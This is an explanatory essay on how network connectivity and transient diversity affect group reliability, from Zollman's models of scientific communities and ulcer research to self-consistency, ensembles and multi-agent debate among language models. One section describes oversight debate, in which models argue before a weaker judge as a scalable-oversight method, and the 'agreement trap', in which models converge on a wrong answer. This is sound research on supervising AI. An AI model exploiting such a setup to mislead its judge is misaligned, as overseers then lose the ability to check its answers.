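# Connectivity and transient diversity in debate and deliberation among language models

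## What do connectivity and transient diversity mean, and which AI systems raise the question?

Connectivity is how much the members of a group see of one another's results while they work on a common problem. Social epistemology, the philosophical study of how communities come to know things, has examined it mainly in science, where the members are researchers and the results come from experiments. Developers who use groups of language models now also have to decide how much connectivity each group should have. They put one question to several models, or several times to the same model, and then count the answers, let the models read and revise one another's work, or have two models argue in front of a judge.

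A group whose members share all their results may be more likely to settle on an error, even though hearing of a colleague's experiment puts a researcher, on average, in a better position to judge. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. At the start they put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so two of them test the new one. Both happen to get discouraging results, each with probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four hear of both results and revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Even the most optimistic researcher drops to 0.46, so all four now work on the old treatment. That work provides no evidence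 about the new one, so they will not discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would have dropped only to about 0.56 and run another trial of the new treatment.

The group in this story fails even though no one in it reasons badly. It fails because its members' beliefs determine which evidence they collect next, and because they all received the same evidence at once, which was misleading by chance.

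### Networks, density and diversity

A communication network is a graph in which each agent is a node and a link means that two agents see each other's results or answers. Its density is the share of all possible links that exist. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a network with E links has density

D = 2E / (N(N − 1)).

Six agents, for instance, form 15 pairs. If they are arranged in a ring and each sees only its two neighbours, there are 6 links and D = 12/30 = 0.4. If everyone sees everyone, there are 15 links, D = 1, and the network is fully connected. A group that never communicates has density 0. A sparse network has low density, meaning each agent sees only a few others, but no agreed threshold separates sparse from dense. Zollman used density to compare small scientific communities, and *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024)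 applied the same measure to language models.

Density doesn't measure where the links are. A chain of six agents and a star of six, with one agent at the hub, both have 5 links and a density of one third. But a mistake at the hub of the star reaches every other agent in one round, while a mistake at one end of the chain takes five rounds to reach the other end. Agents without a direct link can still influence each other. When models revise their answers in a ring of six, an answer can affect the agent on the opposite side if the agents in between adopt it. This takes three rounds instead of the one it would take with a direct link, and that delay is the important effect of missing links here.

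During the delay the group may still hold more than one view. Transient diversity is disagreement that lasts long enough for the group to test rival options and then gives way to agreement. Both halves of the definition count, since a community that argues forever has not, as a community, found anything out. The opposite failing is premature convergence, agreement on one option before anyone has adequately tested the alternatives, which is what befell the four researchers. Sparse networks are only one way to put it off. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* places them beside individual inertia, meaning that people are slow to change what they do, and noise in the transmission of ideas. The Zollman effect is the amount by which a sparse network reaches the truth more often than a fully connected one, and it depends on the parameters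 of the model, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*

### How one model can disagree with itself

Zollman's researchers disagree because they start with different beliefs. Copies of a single language model have the same parameters and receive the same question, so the source of any disagreement is less obvious.

It comes from sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it returns the same text every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two possible tokens have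 probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so a single early difference can change the rest of the solution.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem in which Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops, which is 25 miles. With greedy decoding, Google's model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, overlooking the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions from the same model reached 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing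 the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. This problem is simple enough to follow through four arrangements of models.

### Counting answers: self-consistency and ensembles

Self-consistency means sampling several independent answers from one model and taking the most common. The user prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) and samples many solutions to the same question. Wang and colleagues drew 40 at a time, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. A program then discards the reasoning and counts the final answers. If three samples for Henry's ride end in 40, 25 and 25, the output is 25, even though the two solutions that reached it used different calculations. The count deliberately ignores such differences because Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken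 ones tend to reach different answers. The method needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but difficult for essays.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the chains sampled in self-consistency can all run in parallel because they do not interact. Self-consistency therefore has density 0 as a communication network.

The weak point of voting over one model's samples is the assumption that its mistakes scatter across different answers. If the model is prone to one particular misreading, and six samples in ten come out at 40 while four come out at 25, a larger batch only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. An ensemble of different models is meant to guard against this. An ensemble is any set of models or samples whose separate answers are combined by a rule such as a vote, which is why Wang and colleagues call their own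 method a "self-ensemble". With different models, the user puts the question about Henry to three models with different training, each answers alone, and a program counts the votes. If the answers are again 40, 25 and 25, the result is the same as before, but the variety now comes from differences in training as well as from chance in the draw. Three models that all learned to overlook the last 15 miles are hardly better than one, so the protection depends on error correlation, the degree to which models fail on the same questions or choose the same wrong answers.

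In both methods, disagreement among the models remains unchanged until their answers are counted, and the count then removes it in a single step. No model changes its answer or has a chance to test it against a competing one. Whether anything is lost this way is an empirical question.

### Exchanging answers: multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate, models read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, usually followed by a vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure. Most of its experiments ran three copies of one model for two rounds, though some mixed different models. In the first round, each agent answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' solutions, including their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. Any further rounds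 repeat this step with the new answers. If the agents still disagree after the last round, a majority vote decides in the version that Li and colleagues describe.

In each round after the first, an agent's input consists of the question, the other agents' latest responses, and its own latest response, as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) sets out formally. Connectivity determines which other agents' responses are included. In a debate among six models, each model's prompt includes five other solutions if the network is fully connected and two if it is a ring.

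Suppose the first answers about Henry are again 40, 25 and 25. The agent that answered 40 now has the other two solutions in its prompt. It may work through them, find that its 40 miles run to the end of the ride instead of the second stop, and change to 25. It may also change simply because the two others answered 25. This is conformity, which means adopting an answer because the majority gave it, whatever the reasons for it. The final answer is 25 in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened. If the first answers are 40, 40 and 25, however, the two processes lead to different answers. Mistaken agents that attended to the reasons would change to 25, while conformity would lead the one correct agent to change to 40. No agent would then hold the right answer, so a vote could not recover it.

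When agents revise, they can also arrive at an answer that none of them had proposed. In a sample transcript from Du and colleagues, about the number of gems in a chest, one agent began with 225 and the other with the correct answer, 595. The first agent accepted part of the correct solution but combined it with an invented assumption and got 560. It reached 595 one round later. Du and colleagues note that the procedure doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree.

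Debate designs vary a good deal. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Its own definition requires two or more AI agents that discuss the same task over several rounds and can put forward opposing arguments. This excludes a single model reflecting on its own work, and feedback that flows in only one direction. The usual design in the survey is a fully connected network, in which every agent communicates with every other. The connections stay the same throughout, and the debate ends in a vote. According to the survey, the field adopted this design by convention, not after systematic comparison.

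### Arguing before a judge: oversight debate

The other procedure called debate is meant for scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the primary approaches to this problem. In an oversight debate, models argue about an answer before a less capable judge, human or model, who decides.

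*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and declares a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each agent tries only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the earlier example of Henry's ride, suppose one debater answers 25 and the other 40. The debater for 40 argues that 60 minus 20 is 40. Its opponent replies that those 40 miles run to the end of the ride, and that the second stop came 15 miles before that. The judge can now decide by rereading one phrase of the question, without solving the whole problem. A sum this easy needs no oversight, but the hope is that debate can also narrow down questions the judge could never have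 answered alone.

A debater in this game loses if it changes its position. Irving and colleagues imagine one agent arguing for a holiday in Alaska and another for Bali. The agent for Alaska may object that the passport needed for Bali won't arrive in time, but it loses if it switches to Hawaii. The researchers concede that this rule would be unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but justify it by arguing that fully trained agents would already be using the best arguments available.

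The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version in which the judge may question the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format between consultancy and debate. A proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic takes a position on it and is free to agree, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. Connectivity is a design choice here too, because the critic sees the solution before taking a position, but in each round neither side sees the other's speech before giving its own.

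Elasky and colleagues distinguish their subject, oversight debate, from the multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues, which shares the name "debate". It is more useful to ask whose agreement determines the result than whether there is a judge, since one definition of multi-agent debate that Motger and colleagues quote includes a judge who manages the exchange and obtains the final solution. If participants in multi-agent debate converge, their common answer is the result. In oversight debate, the result is the judge's verdict, and the participants' disagreement serves to inform the judge.

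Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, formally contrast debate with a procedure that lets models change their answers, then build a hybrid of the two. Two models, called consultants, start with different answers, one of them correct. In debate neither may switch, so the judge must always choose between them. Under the alternative rules, each consultant may keep its answer or adopt the other's at every turn, and if they come to agree, the judge only has to check their consensus. They can also agree on the wrong answer, which the paper calls the agreement trap. Multi-agent debate carries the same danger. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, also study both adversarial and cooperative versions of debate. In the cooperative version, the responding debater raises objections in good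 faith to steer the judge towards the truth.

### What the models have in common with a scientific community

Zollman's researchers get new results in every round, which can correct an early run of bad luck as long as somebody is still working on the better option. Models debating Henry's ride have the same 60 miles and two stops to work from in every round, so the comparison with science is only partial. The models can gain arguments from one another, but if they are copies of a single model, any one of them might have sampled those arguments unaided. In both settings, a mistake that everyone sees can sway everyone at once, so that part of the case for sparse networks still applies. The other part of the case is that evidence exposing the mistake arrives over time. This applies to models only if further reasoning can substitute for new evidence, or if the agents can run code or look things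 up between rounds.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Does new evidence arrive between rounds? | What ends the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific community in Zollman's model | Each researcher sees her own results and those of the researchers linked to her | Yes, as long as someone works on the new option | Everyone drops the new option, or everyone becomes almost certain that it is better |
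| Self-consistency | Each sample sees only the question | No; there is one round | A count of the answers |
| Ensemble of different models | Each model sees only the question | No; there is one round | A count of the answers |
| Multi-agent debate | Each model sees the question, its own last answer and the last answers of the models linked to it | Usually not; only other models' answers and reasoning | The models converge, or a vote decides |
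| Oversight debate | Debaters see the question and each other's earlier statements; the judge sees the exchange | Usually not; only further arguments, or parts of the material that a debater reveals to the judge | The judge's verdict |

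## Why can a less connected scientific community be more reliable, and when is it not?

In Zollman's medical example, the researchers' beliefs determine which evidence they see next, so a run of bad luck can do permanent harm. The example is based on a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. They compared it to the position of farmers in Africa who know the yield of their present crop and must decide whether to plant a new seed whose yield they don't know. Zollman replaced the farmers with scientists and the crops with rival methods.

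### A known method and a new one

The agents choose between an old method and a new one. The old method has the same average return in both possible states of the world. The new method's average return is higher than that in one state and lower in the other. Every agent knows these values but not which state is real. In the version Zollman simulated, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, the old method succeeds in 50% of trials, the new one in either 50.1% or 49.9%, and each agent runs 1,000 trials a round. An agent uses the new method whenever she thinks it more likely than not to be better. She never tries a method she thinks is inferior just to learn about it.

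At the end of the round she sees her own result and those of the agents linked to her, and applies Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that the new method is better divided by the probability that it is worse:

new odds = old odds × P(result | new method better) / P(result | new method worse).

If she sees several results, she multiplies by one such fraction for each result. She infers nothing from a neighbour's choice of method, although a cleverer agent might use it to guess what results the neighbour had seen elsewhere.

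Any result of the old method is equally probable in both states, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Once every agent's probability is below one half, they all use the old method, and no belief in the community ever changes again. A community that wrongly agrees on the new method eventually corrects itself, because it keeps testing that method and the results show that it is worse. Zollman accordingly notes that when the old method is better, convergence on the truth is guaranteed and the network affects only the speed. Restricting communication can therefore protect a community only against giving up a better new method too soon.

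### Two unlucky results

In the four-researcher example, each discouraging result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Two such results multiply the odds by four ninths, which brings even the most optimistic researcher's probability below one half. If the new treatment really is better, both results are discouraging with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the community abandons it in the first round about one time in six.

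With only her own result, she would have run another trial. Suppose she never hears of her colleague's result and continues alone, with the same likelihoods in every later trial. An encouraging result, which has probability 0.6, would raise her credence back to 0.66, while another discouraging one would make her give up. By the standard formula for such a random walk, the probability that she never gives up is one third. Not knowing her colleague's result therefore creates a one-in-three chance of finding the better treatment where there was none, provided that she can eventually tell the others.

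Sharing also has advantages in the same example. With probability 0.48, one of the first two results is encouraging and the other discouraging. If the researchers share them, the results cancel out and both researchers continue testing. If each sees only her own result and the researcher who began at 0.51 gets the discouraging one, she drops to 0.41 and stops. Arithmetic on one round with four people can't show which effect is larger in the long run. Zollman drew no general lesson from the example and turned to simulation.

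### The cycle, the wheel and the complete graph

Bala and Goyal studied infinitely many agents on a line, each seeing only the results of the agents on either side of her. Under mild conditions on the initial beliefs, such a community is certain to converge on the truth. When they added a "royal family", a group whose results everyone sees, convergence was no longer certain, because a run of unlucky results there can mislead every agent at once. Zollman asked whether small communities behave the same way, and whether the harm comes from the family's privileged position or from the number of links.

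He compared three networks of up to about ten agents. In a cycle, each agent has two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one agent is also linked to everyone else. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other. The new method was better in every run, and the agents began with random beliefs between 0 and 1 about whether it was. A run ended when all of them used the old method, or when all of them put the probability that the new one was better above 0.9999. Over 10,000 runs, communities on the cycle reached the truth most often, followed by those on the wheel and then those on the complete graph. The complete graph did worst even though it has no privileged agent, so the harm must come from the number of links.

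The networks ranked in the reverse order for speed. Among the runs that reached the truth, those on the complete graph took far fewer rounds than those on the cycle, and those on the wheel fell in between.

Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six agents. For six agents, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network. Only clustering, the degree to which an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other, improved the prediction further, and more clustering meant more failures. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the community in two. The five fastest networks were complete or missing at most three links.

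To find the mechanism, he compared the complete graph of six agents with the most reliable network of that size, over 100 runs. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many agents changed methods in the complete graph as in the other network. When only one agent still used the new method, the complete graph was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. One agent produces the same amount of evidence in either network, so the second difference must come from what the agents already believed. Beliefs in the complete graph were closer to one half, where a single bad result is enough to make an agent switch methods.

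Good results also spread slowly through a sparse network, so greater reliability takes more time. In the six-agent networks, a small gain in the chance of success could mean a large increase in the time it took. Zollman did not say whether this trade-off is worthwhile in general. More links are better for a community that needs an answer quickly or whose first guesses are probably close to the truth, but if it must be right however long that takes, fewer are better, as long as the network doesn't split into separate groups.

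The finding also bears on an older question in the philosophy of science, Philip Kitcher's question of how a community can keep some of its members working on a theory they believe to be wrong. He answered that a scientist may back the less promising theory for the credit she would get if it succeeded. In Zollman's communities, scientists pursue different theories because they have seen different evidence, and none of them works on a theory she disbelieves.

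The model assumes that everyone knows the value of the old method, and that the new one can have only a few possible values, which everyone also knows. Zollman acknowledged that these assumptions are strong, but defended them by pointing to Larry Laudan's account of theory choice, in which scientists pick the theory they expect to solve the most problems. They can estimate this from an established theory's long record, but a new theory has no record until somebody tries it.

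### Stomach ulcers and stubborn scientists

Three years later, Zollman relaxed both assumptions and applied the argument to a historical case, the search for the cause of peptic ulcers. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria were responsible, and the rival theory of excess acid appeared at almost the same time. Both theories had supporting evidence for decades. Several researchers saw bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals, and from 1915 doctors relieved ulcer symptoms with antacids. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in any of them and concluded that the earlier sightings were contamination.

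Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Interest revived only in the late 1970s, after it became clear that controlling acid relieved ulcers without curing them. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution containing it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

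Palmer had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. A silver stain would have revealed it, but laboratories used silver stains mainly for nerve tissue. There is no sign of misconduct, and a doctor who read a large, careful study and favored the acid theory was following the evidence. Zollman argues that the study had too much influence, and that scientists might have accepted the bacterial theory sooner if fewer of them had read the study or found it convincing.

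The case fits the model less well than it first appears. In the model, misleading results come from chance, and further trials will probably correct them. Palmer's mistake was in his method, so anyone who repeated the study with the same stain would have repeated the mistake. Keeping the paper from some researchers would have helped only if some of them had then used a different method.

In the 2010 model, an agent's opinion of each method is a beta distribution, a curve over success rates from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is her estimate of the success rate. After s successes in n trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s, so the initial parameters act like a record of earlier successes and failures. Trials of either method now provide evidence about that method, but still none about the other. An agent who starts with too low an opinion of the better method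 may therefore never try it. With initial parameters drawn at random between 0 and 4, the three networks finished in the same order as before.

Large initial parameters make an agent stubborn, meaning that new evidence changes its estimate less. If two agents both estimate a success rate of 0.5, one with α = β = 2 and the other with α = β = 3,000, and each sees 470 successes in 1,000 trials, the first lowers its estimate to 0.470 and the second to 0.496. Zollman raised the upper limit on the initial parameters in communities of seven agents. With a limit of 1,000, the cycle was still the most reliable network. Near 3,000, all three networks did about equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme. With still higher limits, the order reversed and the complete graph was by far the most reliable.

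Stubborn agents don't drop a method after a few bad batches, whoever reports them, so they can safely share all their results. On a cycle, they see too little evidence to overcome their starting opinions, and many of these communities were still divided when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counted these as failures. Some might have agreed in a longer run, so the exact failure rate depends on the deadline, but 10,000 rounds is already a long time to go without an answer. Few links and strong opinions each keep rival methods in use for a while, but together they do so for too long, which is why Zollman recommends *transient* diversity rather than diversity as such.

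### How hard does the problem have to be?

Zollman had stated that the three networks rank in the same order whatever the difference in payoff between the methods. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by rerunning his 2007 model over a much wider range of settings. They varied the new method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the size of the community from 4 to 100 agents, and the number of trials per round from one to several thousand. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times and compared the cycle with the complete graph.

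With 10 agents and 1,000 trials a round, the Zollman effect was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time. From 52.5% upwards it was gone. The reason lies in how informative a batch of trials is. If the new method's success rate is either 0.5 + f or 0.5 − f, a batch with k successes in n trials multiplies the odds by

((0.5 + f) / (0.5 − f))^(2k − n).

The batch is therefore misleading whenever fewer than half its trials succeed. The table's two middle columns follow from this formula and the binomial distribution, and the last column gives the findings of Rosenstock and colleagues.

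| Success rate of the new method | Batches of 1,000 trials that point the wrong way | What an average batch does to the odds | Zollman effect with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | Multiplies them by 1.008 | Largest of the three |
| 0.51 | 25% | Multiplies them by 2.2 | Under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | Multiplies them by about 150 | None |

When the better method succeeds with probability 0.501, as in Zollman's model, a batch of a thousand trials is hardly more reliable than a coin toss for identifying it. At 0.525, one average batch raises an undecided agent's confidence in the better method from 0.5 to more than 0.99, so few communities will then abandon it, however many links they have.

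With the success rate fixed at 0.51, the advantage of less connected communities grew as the number of trials per round fell. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that an agent needs about the same total number of trials to make up her mind, however many each round contains. With fewer trials per round, she reconsiders more often and has more chances to give up on the better option after a short misleading run.

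Large communities hardly benefited from having fewer links. With 100 agents and success rates of 0.501 and 0.5 for the two methods, the complete graph reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took about 20 rounds on average. The cycle reached it in 100% of runs but took about 1,977 rounds, roughly a hundred times as many. In a large complete graph, every agent sees so many trials each round that a misleading total becomes less likely. A large community is also likely to include someone who starts with a stronger belief in the new method. The highest of ten random starting beliefs is 0.91 on average, and the highest of a hundred is 0.99.

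So the effect appears when the two methods are nearly equal, the community is small, and each round brings little data. Evidence is scarce under all three conditions, and Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to recommend that scientists share less of it when they already have too little. They would prefer to have more stubborn or exploratory agents, who keep investigating both theories even when one looks less promising, or to set a standard for how much data a community needs before it confirms or rejects a theory. Either remedy would prevent premature convergence while letting everyone use all the data.

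How far this weakens Zollman's result depends on which problems real communities face. Most settings in the wider range show no effect, but the effect could still be common in practice, because nobody knows how often each setting occurs. Scientists also settle easy questions quickly, so the questions that stay open for years are disproportionately hard. Rosenstock and colleagues say they can't tell which real communities fall within the range, and they conclude only that confidence in the effect should decrease to some degree. They never found the complete graph to be the more reliable of the two in this model, though having fewer links only slowed the community down when it didn't improve reliability.

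Debates among language models usually meet the condition that the community be small, since they often have only three agents. It is harder to tell whether they meet the other two conditions, because a round of debate adds new arguments but seldom new trials.

### Agents who explore

The complete graph can do better than less connected networks when agents sometimes try the method they think worse. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) models such agents. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe the model, eight agents track each method's average past return, using their own results and their neighbours'. In every round, an agent uses the method with the higher average with probability 1 − ε, and the other with probability ε. The worse method always returns 0. The better one returns a random amount with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, so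 a single try gives a negative return about 46% of the time.

Agents on the cycle earned more on average than agents on the complete graph when ε was low, but less when it was high. The two values at which Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model, 0.05 and 0.35, illustrate why. Suppose all eight agents have come to prefer the same method. With ε at 0.05, the probability that none of them tries the other method in a given round is 0.66. With ε at 0.35, it is 0.03, so someone is nearly always collecting evidence on the neglected method. The community can then still change its preference after agreeing, and wide sharing loses most of its danger while keeping its benefits. The measure of success here is the average return over all rounds, which also penalises a slow community for the time it spends on the worse method.

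When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better method's mean return or reduced the spread of its returns, the advantages of both the cycle and the complete graph shrank. In this model too, the network matters only when the methods are hard to tell apart.

An agent who explores by trying the method she thinks is worse bears the expected loss herself, while everyone linked to her shares what she learns. Kummerfeld and Zollman use "scientific state of nature" to mean the condition of scientists whom institutions leave to make their own choices. Their simulations challenge the presumption that science does best in this condition, and they conclude that actively encouraging unpopular, risky research would sometimes improve the outcome.

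### Larger communities and different models

Zollman's exhaustive search covered only groups of up to six agents, and density and size may interact in larger ones. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, varied density and size independently in random networks of up to 96 agents, with beta-distributed beliefs and success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. They measured accuracy as the share of agents who favoured the better method at a deadline. After 2,000 rounds, lower density meant higher accuracy only in communities of up to eight agents. In larger ones the best density was about 35%, because in sparser networks the better method had not yet spread to everyone. After 10,000 rounds, lower density meant higher accuracy in communities of up to 12, and the best density for larger ones fell to about 20%.

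This result is consistent with the perfect record that Rosenstock and colleagues found for the cycle of 100 agents, because a very sparse network does best when there is no deadline. They let every run continue until the community agreed, which took nearly 2,000 rounds on average.

Two networks can also have the same average accuracy but very different risks. In communities of 48, Jonard and colleagues found that about 80% of agents were right after 2,000 rounds both at the lowest possible density, about 4%, and at a density of 78%. In each run of the sparse communities, roughly that share of agents was right, and always more than half. In the dense communities, everyone was right in about three-quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. If the agents had voted at that point, the sparse communities would have chosen the better method every time, and the dense ones about three times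 in four. A group that ends its deliberation with a vote doesn't need full agreement first, so average accuracy understates how well a sparse network suits it.

Both the number of links and their arrangement matter. In a second set of simulations, Jonard and colleagues divided 96 agents into tightly connected groups with very few links between them, then redirected some links at random across the whole community. The first few redirected links greatly improved accuracy. Groups of 12, 16 or 24 did best when about a tenth of the links had been redirected. Each group could then settle on a method on its own and still learn from the others if it had chosen badly.

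Simulation remains the main source of evidence about large communities. Zollman (2025) notes that a laboratory experiment might alter the network among five or ten people, but that doing so for a thousand or ten thousand would be difficult. Using language models largely removes this difficulty, because a program controls which answers each model receives.

Later work suggests that a sparse network is one of several ways to make a community more reliable. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared network density with community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties. All of these affect accuracy, but improving it often requires a lot of resources. This matters for any group that must pay for each trial or each answer from a model.

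There is less agreement about whether transient diversity is essential. Rosenstock and colleagues regard the need for it as a robust result because it held in all the models they examined, but those models are closely related. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019) used a model with a different structure and found that diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions. They concluded that diversity is sometimes not the main cause of efficient inquiry, and that the influence of any single factor depends heavily on the underlying model. Both positions are compatible with Zollman's mechanism. If a community can permanently stop collecting evidence about the better option, something has to keep that option in use, but diversity may not be needed in communities where this can't happen.

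Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, question how these models represent a scientist's opinion. They start from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when it is compared with a rival. Their "pluralist" agents keep a separate set of beliefs for each theory and a weight for how strongly they favour it, while "monist" agents fit everything they observe into one model. Their example is the eighteenth-century question of whether a burning solid releases a substance and loses mass, as in the phlogiston theory, or takes up a gas and gains mass, as in the oxygen theory.

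In one experiment, 24 pluralist agents first saw evidence that favoured phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence changed to favour oxygen, but only four agents could still see it clearly. When the agents shared their weights, the other twenty came to favour oxygen almost completely. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the twenty had still not got that far when the simulation ended, and moved towards oxygen even more slowly than agents who didn't communicate. A monist agent has no weights to share. It can adjust its estimates but can't register that the explanation has changed.

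Hallgren and colleagues also compared networks, and found that the change of theory spread fastest on the complete graph and on a wheel whose hub was one of the four well-informed agents. It spread more slowly between two tightly connected groups with a few links between them, and on the cycle it was still under way after 600 rounds. The sparse networks could not have benefited in the way Zollman describes, because the agents receive observations whatever they believe and both theories remain available throughout. The agents also pass on judgements they have already formed, whereas Zollman's scientists pass on experimental results and leave their colleagues to judge them. Language models in a debate do something in between, since each sends the others a finished answer and the reasoning behind it.

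## What happens when human groups and groups of model agents search for a good solution?

Zollman's scientists choose between only two methods, and the choice is hard because results are noisy. Other problems are hard because there are too many options. An engineer who tests a design may learn quite precisely how good it is, but she can't test every design. To study groups in this position, experimenters let each member try one option per round, then show her its payoff and what some of the other members tried and earned. No other experiments on people or language models resemble the models of scientific communities as closely.

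### How a group gets stuck

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a group's search for a good solution in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). In simulations of this kind, a solution is a string of digits, and an agent explores by changing one digit and keeping the change if the payoff rises. The payoffs form a landscape in which each point is a solution, its height is the payoff, and a step changes one digit. If every digit contributes to the payoff independently, the landscape is smooth, with a single peak that an agent can reach from anywhere by going uphill. If a digit's contribution depends on other digits, the landscape is rugged, with several peaks of different heights. An agent on a low peak then gets stuck, because changing any one digit lowers the payoff.

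Suppose solutions have three digits. The solution 111 scores 90, 000 scores 60, 110 scores 55, and all the others score 50 or less. One agent is at 000 and another is at 110. The second agent can reach 111 by changing her last digit. But if she sees the first agent's solution, she will copy it, since 60 is more than 55. Both agents will then be stuck at 000, because changing any one digit lowers the score. If she hadn't seen it, she would probably have found 111 within a few tries, and the first agent could then have copied her.

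The agents converge prematurely here because one of them left a promising starting point when she copied a solution that was better than her own. Unlike Zollman's researchers, who were led astray by misleading evidence, neither agent has received any.

The agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation copied the best solution they could see, as Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) explain in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. In the long run, a fully connected group did worse on complex problems than a group on a lattice, where each agent was linked only to its nearest neighbors. A smooth landscape has no lower peak to get stuck on, so fast copying saves time without that risk.

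### People on shorter and longer paths

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the prediction on people in 256 web-based experiments. Groups of sixteen searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds everyone chose a point, having seen the earlier choices and payoffs of the three people linked to them. The experiment used eight networks. Each gave every person three links but arranged them differently, so the networks differed in average path length,

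ℓ = Σ d(u, v) / (N(N − 1)),

where d(u, v) is the number of links on the shortest route from u to v, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different members. It ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. If a discovery travels one link per round, it takes about two rounds on average to reach another member of the fastest network and almost four in the slowest.

Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on landscapes with the features that should have favoured slower networks. Groups that shared results also did better on average than people who searched independently. The size of the network effect is uncertain because there were only eight networks. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalysed 232 of the games in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*. Each additional link of average path length was associated with a payoff about 4.65 points lower on a 100-point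 scale. The p-value was 0.01 when they counted every game separately, but rose to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, when they averaged the games on each network.

People copy each other enough to narrow a group's search. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked participants to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when a different one was equally good. This does no harm when the solutions are equally good, but it would if the neglected one were better. Goldstone and colleagues (2013), in *Learning along with others*, report that the best network depends systematically on the difficulty of the search space, so the result on Mason and Watts's map may not hold for other problems.

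Mason and Watts thought their result differed from Lazer and Friedman's simulation because their participants copied only partially and imprecisely, which kept some variety in the group while good solutions spread. Later work offers two other explanations, one based on the landscape and one on the rule people use for copying. The studies also differed in design. Lazer and Friedman compared a complete graph with a much sparser network, while all eight of Mason and Watts's networks had 24 of 120 possible links, a density of 0.2. Mason and Watts's result therefore concerns how to arrange a fixed number of links, not how many there should be.

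### Discoveries that depend on earlier discoveries

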